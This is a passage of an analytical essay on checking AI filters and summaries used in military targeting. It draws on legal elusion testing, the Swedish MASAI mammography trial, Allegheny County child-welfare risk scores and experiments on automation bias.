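Nobody can answer for what a filter leaves out until somebody measures it. Lawyers have done this for years, because a company in a lawsuit may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Doctors have tested software that sorts X-ray images, and one American county discovered that its child-welfare staff had been using wrong risk scores. People in these fields can often find out later whether the software was right, which is much harder in targeting.

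### Reading a sample of the discards

Elusion is the share of a filter's discards that are relevant. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) explains how to sample the kept documents as well and estimate recall from the two results.

The filter in the earlier example kept 500 of 10,000 leads and discarded 9,500. Suppose analysts read a random 500 of the discards and find two real leads. The elusion rate is 2/500, or 0.4%, which suggests the filter missed about 38 real leads in all. If 160 of the kept leads are real, the estimated recall is 160/(160 + 38), or 81%.

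This estimate depends on only two documents. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from 0.05% to 1.44%, or from about 5 missed leads to 137. Recall could be from 54% to 97%, so the headquarters would not know whether its filter caught nearly all the real leads or missed nearly half of them. If analysts read 1,500 discards and found six real leads, the range would narrow to about 14 to 83 missed leads, and recall to 66% to 92%. At three minutes per lead, the larger sample would take 75 hours a month, roughly half of one analyst's time. Reading all the discards would take 475 hours.

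A sample with no misses still leaves some doubt. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, give a rule of thumb: if a sample of n discards contains nothing relevant, the true elusion rate is probably no higher than 3/n. For a sample of 500, that is 0.6%, so the filter could have missed as many as 57 leads.

A low elusion rate can also coincide with poor recall. In one of the paper's examples, only 5% of the discards are relevant, but the review found only 55% of the relevant documents because the discards outnumber the kept documents nine to one. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on whose software is used.

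Staff can check target folders for missing items in the same way, possibly with less work. If the filter omits the one document that clears a site from one folder in five, analysts who reread the discarded material for 20 folders would find about four such documents. They would have to look for signs of civilian use as well as weapons, because a checker who looked only for mentions of weapons would discard the flour distributor's licence again.

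Ahmadia and colleagues also warn that a test covers only one configuration of a model on one set of documents, so changing the model, instructions or documents may require a new test. An elusion test of a Maven filter that used Claude would therefore reveal little about how the same filter performs with Grok.

### When the discards look clean but the review is poor

An elusion test, which samples the documents a filter discarded, can miss errors that people make after the filter. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a June 2026 study in which the law firm Redgrave reviewed the same 45,004 documents about opioid marketing twice, once with a language model and once with older software that learned from the decisions of 24 human reviewers. A sample of the older software's discards contained nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. But an expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents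 from the whole collection, without knowing how either review had classified them, and found that the true recall of that review was about 64%.

The human reviewers had marked many relevant documents as irrelevant. The elusion test missed these errors because it covered only the documents the software had discarded, and the software had also been trained on those errors. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, cites an earlier comparison in which tests of discards alone overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. Its author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks on companies, but the Redgrave result comes from lawyers who normally work under those checks.

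In targeting, a second analyst should therefore also sample the leads that people rejected. In the earlier example, 8 of the 314 leads the reviewer rejected were real. The second analyst should not know the reviewer's decision at first, because it may influence her own. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that checkers then look at the original decision, reconsider any disagreements and log every answer they change.

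Even a careful checker makes mistakes. The Redgrave expert first marked 73 documents as relevant. After reading the language model's reasons, he decided he had missed another ten, or 12% of the new total. An intelligence analyst has a harder job because she can usually tell whether a report concerns the depot but not whether it is true. An elusion test therefore measures how often the filter disagrees with good analysts, and it cannot detect mistakes that both make.

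Courts disagree about how much checking to require. ACEDS reports that judges in two large American cases, about Uber and insulin prices, ordered companies to sample the documents that people had reviewed as well as those the software had discarded. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 another judge declined to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates, which measure the share of discarded documents that are relevant, for a language-model review. The plaintiffs first had to identify a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. That is difficult without seeing the discarded documents, and outsiders trying to find out what a targeting filter missed have the same problem.

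### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI triage can help comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

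Sánchez (2026) summarises the earlier results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and their reading workload fell by 44%. These results did not show how many cancers each procedure had missed, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

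Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published that count in January:

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (the medical term for recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

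The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The true rate with AI could be from 35% lower to 18% higher, but the researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase under 20%. The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant.

With AI, the radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening without harm, and some might never have made the woman ill. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so it cannot show how many of the additional findings helped patients.

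The software in MASAI also never discarded a mammogram. One radiologist instead of two read each mammogram with a low score, and could still notice a cancer the software had rated as harmless. A targeting system with this design would send every lead to at least one analyst and use the ranking to decide which leads get a second. For 10,000 leads at three minutes each, the first reading alone would take 500 hours. That would be feasible for a small set of deliberate targets, but probably not for everything the sensors collect.

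MASAI had several other advantages that targeting staffs may find hard to reproduce. The researchers followed the women for years and learned which all-clear results had been wrong. Targeting staffs may never learn what a bombed depot held, and nobody may ever search a site that the filter rejected. Mammograms are also fairly uniform, and tumours don't adapt to avoid detection, whereas a militia can move its weapons or change its habits. The trial also had a fixed threshold, while the officers who described Lavender said that staff lowered theirs when they ran short of targets.

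A software update can also change which cases a threshold selects. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version of the software used in the MASAI trial gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version. This update was an improvement, but a hospital that kept its cut-off at 10 would still be using a different filter from the one in the trial.

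Medicine has also had failures when nobody made these measurements. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted software that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the software missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see the overall pattern. Analysts who open one target folder at a time have much the same problem.

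Armed forces could test a filter against known outcomes, for example by running it on old files about sites that their troops later entered and searched. The test would show whether the filter had kept the documents that turned out to matter. The searched sites would not be typical, however, since troops enter only some places.

### Staff who resisted wrong scores

People can sometimes correct software's mistakes if they have other information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who answered calls about possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and decided which families the county should investigate. From August 2016, software used government records to give most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled some high-risk cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave those uninvestigated.

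The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the software wrong values, including zeros for some records. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with the scores the software should have shown. Staff had called for an investigation in 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory", but in only 57% of those that should not have had the label.

Staff did better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Families in the first group were also more likely to receive services after an investigation, so staff had probably noticed real risks that the software understated.

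The result for scores that were too high is closer to the main danger in targeting, that software will mark an ordinary depot as a weapons store. Staff did resist these scores, but only modestly, by nine percentage points. The comparison has limits, because a wrong score did not mean that a child was safe, and staff were supposed to consider more than the score. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones.

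De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some likely reasons for the staff's success but could not test them. Staff heard the allegation and could look up the family's records themselves, so they did not have to rely on the software's version. They had also learned to do the job before the software arrived. An officer with only a summary of the depot file lacks these advantages, but she might have them if she could open the original reports and had regularly assessed sites without a model.

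That experience may fade if people stop using it. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who looked for bowel growths called adenomas. After their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared only two three-month periods, so a change in patients could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, targeting staffs may need regular practice without the software.

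### Making reviewers think before they see the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think harder when they decide, such as a checklist, a pause or a request to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 online participants. They looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the cases it had missed the right ingredient.

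Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. These were the results for picking the right ingredient:

| Cases | No AI | AI with an immediate explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Cases where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

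When the AI was wrong, seeing its suggestion immediately lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the forcing steps recovered 19 of those points. The steps made almost no difference to overall accuracy, so people must have made slightly less use of good advice. We can infer from the figures that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. In targeting, that could be a good trade-off if a mistaken strike is much worse than a missed target.

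The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. A 30-second wait would add just over eight hours of staff time for 1,000 targets, but it might do nothing for an officer who spends it on another case. Participants found the forcing versions more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Maven users' preferences may therefore be a poor guide to how well they catch a model's mistakes.

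The military experiments give mixed evidence on whether reviewers should make their own judgment before seeing advice. The cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested and the participants in the simulated drone strikes all did so, but only the cadets mostly resisted wrong advice. Unlike the drone-strike participants, the cadets could still check the image after seeing the advice, so judging first may work best when reviewers can go back to the evidence. Neither experiment tested showing the advice first.

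For the depot, an officer would have to read the file and write down her view before opening the summary. At one minute per item, the 34 items would take 34 minutes. A headquarters with 100 such folders would need a large staff to do this for all of them in a day, but it could do it for ten chosen at random in under six hours. It would then learn how often the summary changed the officer's mind and in which direction.

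A similar step could help when the drafts offer a narrow set of options. Commanders could write down their own preferred option before reading the drafts, or a standard form could always include waiting and dropping the target as options. Buçinca and colleagues did not test anything like this, since their participants chose from fixed lists.

### Explanations, confidence figures and source links

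People can miss a machine's errors even when it explains its suggestions, though software designers often hope explanations will help. In the meal experiment, people who got an explanation with the suggestion found the right ingredient in only 8% of the cases where the AI was wrong. In another version, the AI also gave its percentage confidence when it was uncertain, which made no significant difference.

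The fluency of a language model's explanations can make them more useful or more misleading. In the Redgrave study, the researchers showed the expert the model's reasons and citations for 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. The explanations may have corrected his mistakes or only persuaded him. Cameron points out that no second expert judged which it was, and that the researchers did not test whether the explanations could also persuade him to change correct answers.

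Links to sources are easier to check than reasons, but a link does not guarantee that the model interpreted the document correctly. In the research reports that Singha Roy and colleagues tested, some systems had not opened most of the documents they cited. Links also lead only to what the summary used, so an officer who clicked every link in the depot summary would find the informant's report but not the licence, if the model had left it out. Listing each unused item in one line might help, but none of these experiments tested such a list.

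Sánchez cites a review of safeguards for language models that favors three measures over written justifications: identified sources, a clear display of uncertainty and a procedure for escalating difficult cases. For the depot, "one second-hand source, fourteen months old" would probably be more useful than "70% confident", because it gives the officer something to check.

A more capable model does not automatically improve its user's decisions. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now old, and the trial did not test whether better training or a better interface would help. But a doctor who cannot tell when the model is right gains little from its accuracy, and an officer using a better model could have the same difficulty.

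### A second independent summary

Comparing two summaries of the same file can reveal choices of wording and emphasis that a reader would miss in one. But two language models tend to make the same errors. If each summary has a 30% chance of leaving out the licence, both will leave it out 9% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 17% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.4. A person working from the original reports would therefore probably be a better second author than another model.

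Whoever writes the second summary should not read the first one beforehand. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A second summary adds work, because the officer has to read both and someone has to resolve the differences.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another design, used in a trial called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result, so the software could not influence their initial readings. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had considered it clear. This procedure found more cancers than the usual one.

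A smaller experiment shows that the order matters. Ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them, according to Sánchez. The sample was small and contained an unusual number of AI errors, but the result is further evidence that reviewers may miss what an AI omits.

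In targeting, the equivalent would be for analysts to assess the depot first. Software would then search other databases, public maps and business listings for evidence of civilian use, and if it found any, the folder would go back for discussion. This search would run even if no reviewer suspected a problem, unlike the image comparison that US staff could request before the Minab strike.

### What armed forces are known to do

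Each measure deals with some faults and leaves others alone. Public accounts of military practice describe a few partial equivalents:

| Measure | Fault it addresses | Closest known military practice |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling the discards | Missing items and missing leads | Israeli staff reportedly sampled the names that Lavender selected, which tests precision but not recall |
| One reader for every case, more for high scores | Low rank, and missing leads if nothing is discarded | US staffs put targets in order of priority, but sensors collect more than people can read |
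| Access to the original evidence | Slanted wording and low rank | US target folders must cite their sources |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Slanted wording, low rank and, if the commander drafts an option, a narrow menu | West Point cadets did this in an experiment |
| Stated uncertainty and source links | Slanted wording | US intelligence analysts must explain their uncertainty |
| A second independent summary | Slanted wording, and missing items if its author has the unfiltered material | US agencies vet the intelligence behind a target, though not always from separate records |

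Outsiders cannot tell from CSIS's description of Maven whether American staffs sample what its filters discard. *Beyond Targeting*, published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends that the Pentagon's AI office pay for data and evaluation support teams at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. These teams could run elusion tests, but the recommendation is mainly about developing and deploying the software.

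International agreements focus more on training. Kahn and colleagues cite a political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. A draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the same bias. Kahn and colleagues add that states are still working out which methods work best.

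Training alone may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult language model suggestions that had serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the other half, whose suggestions had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.
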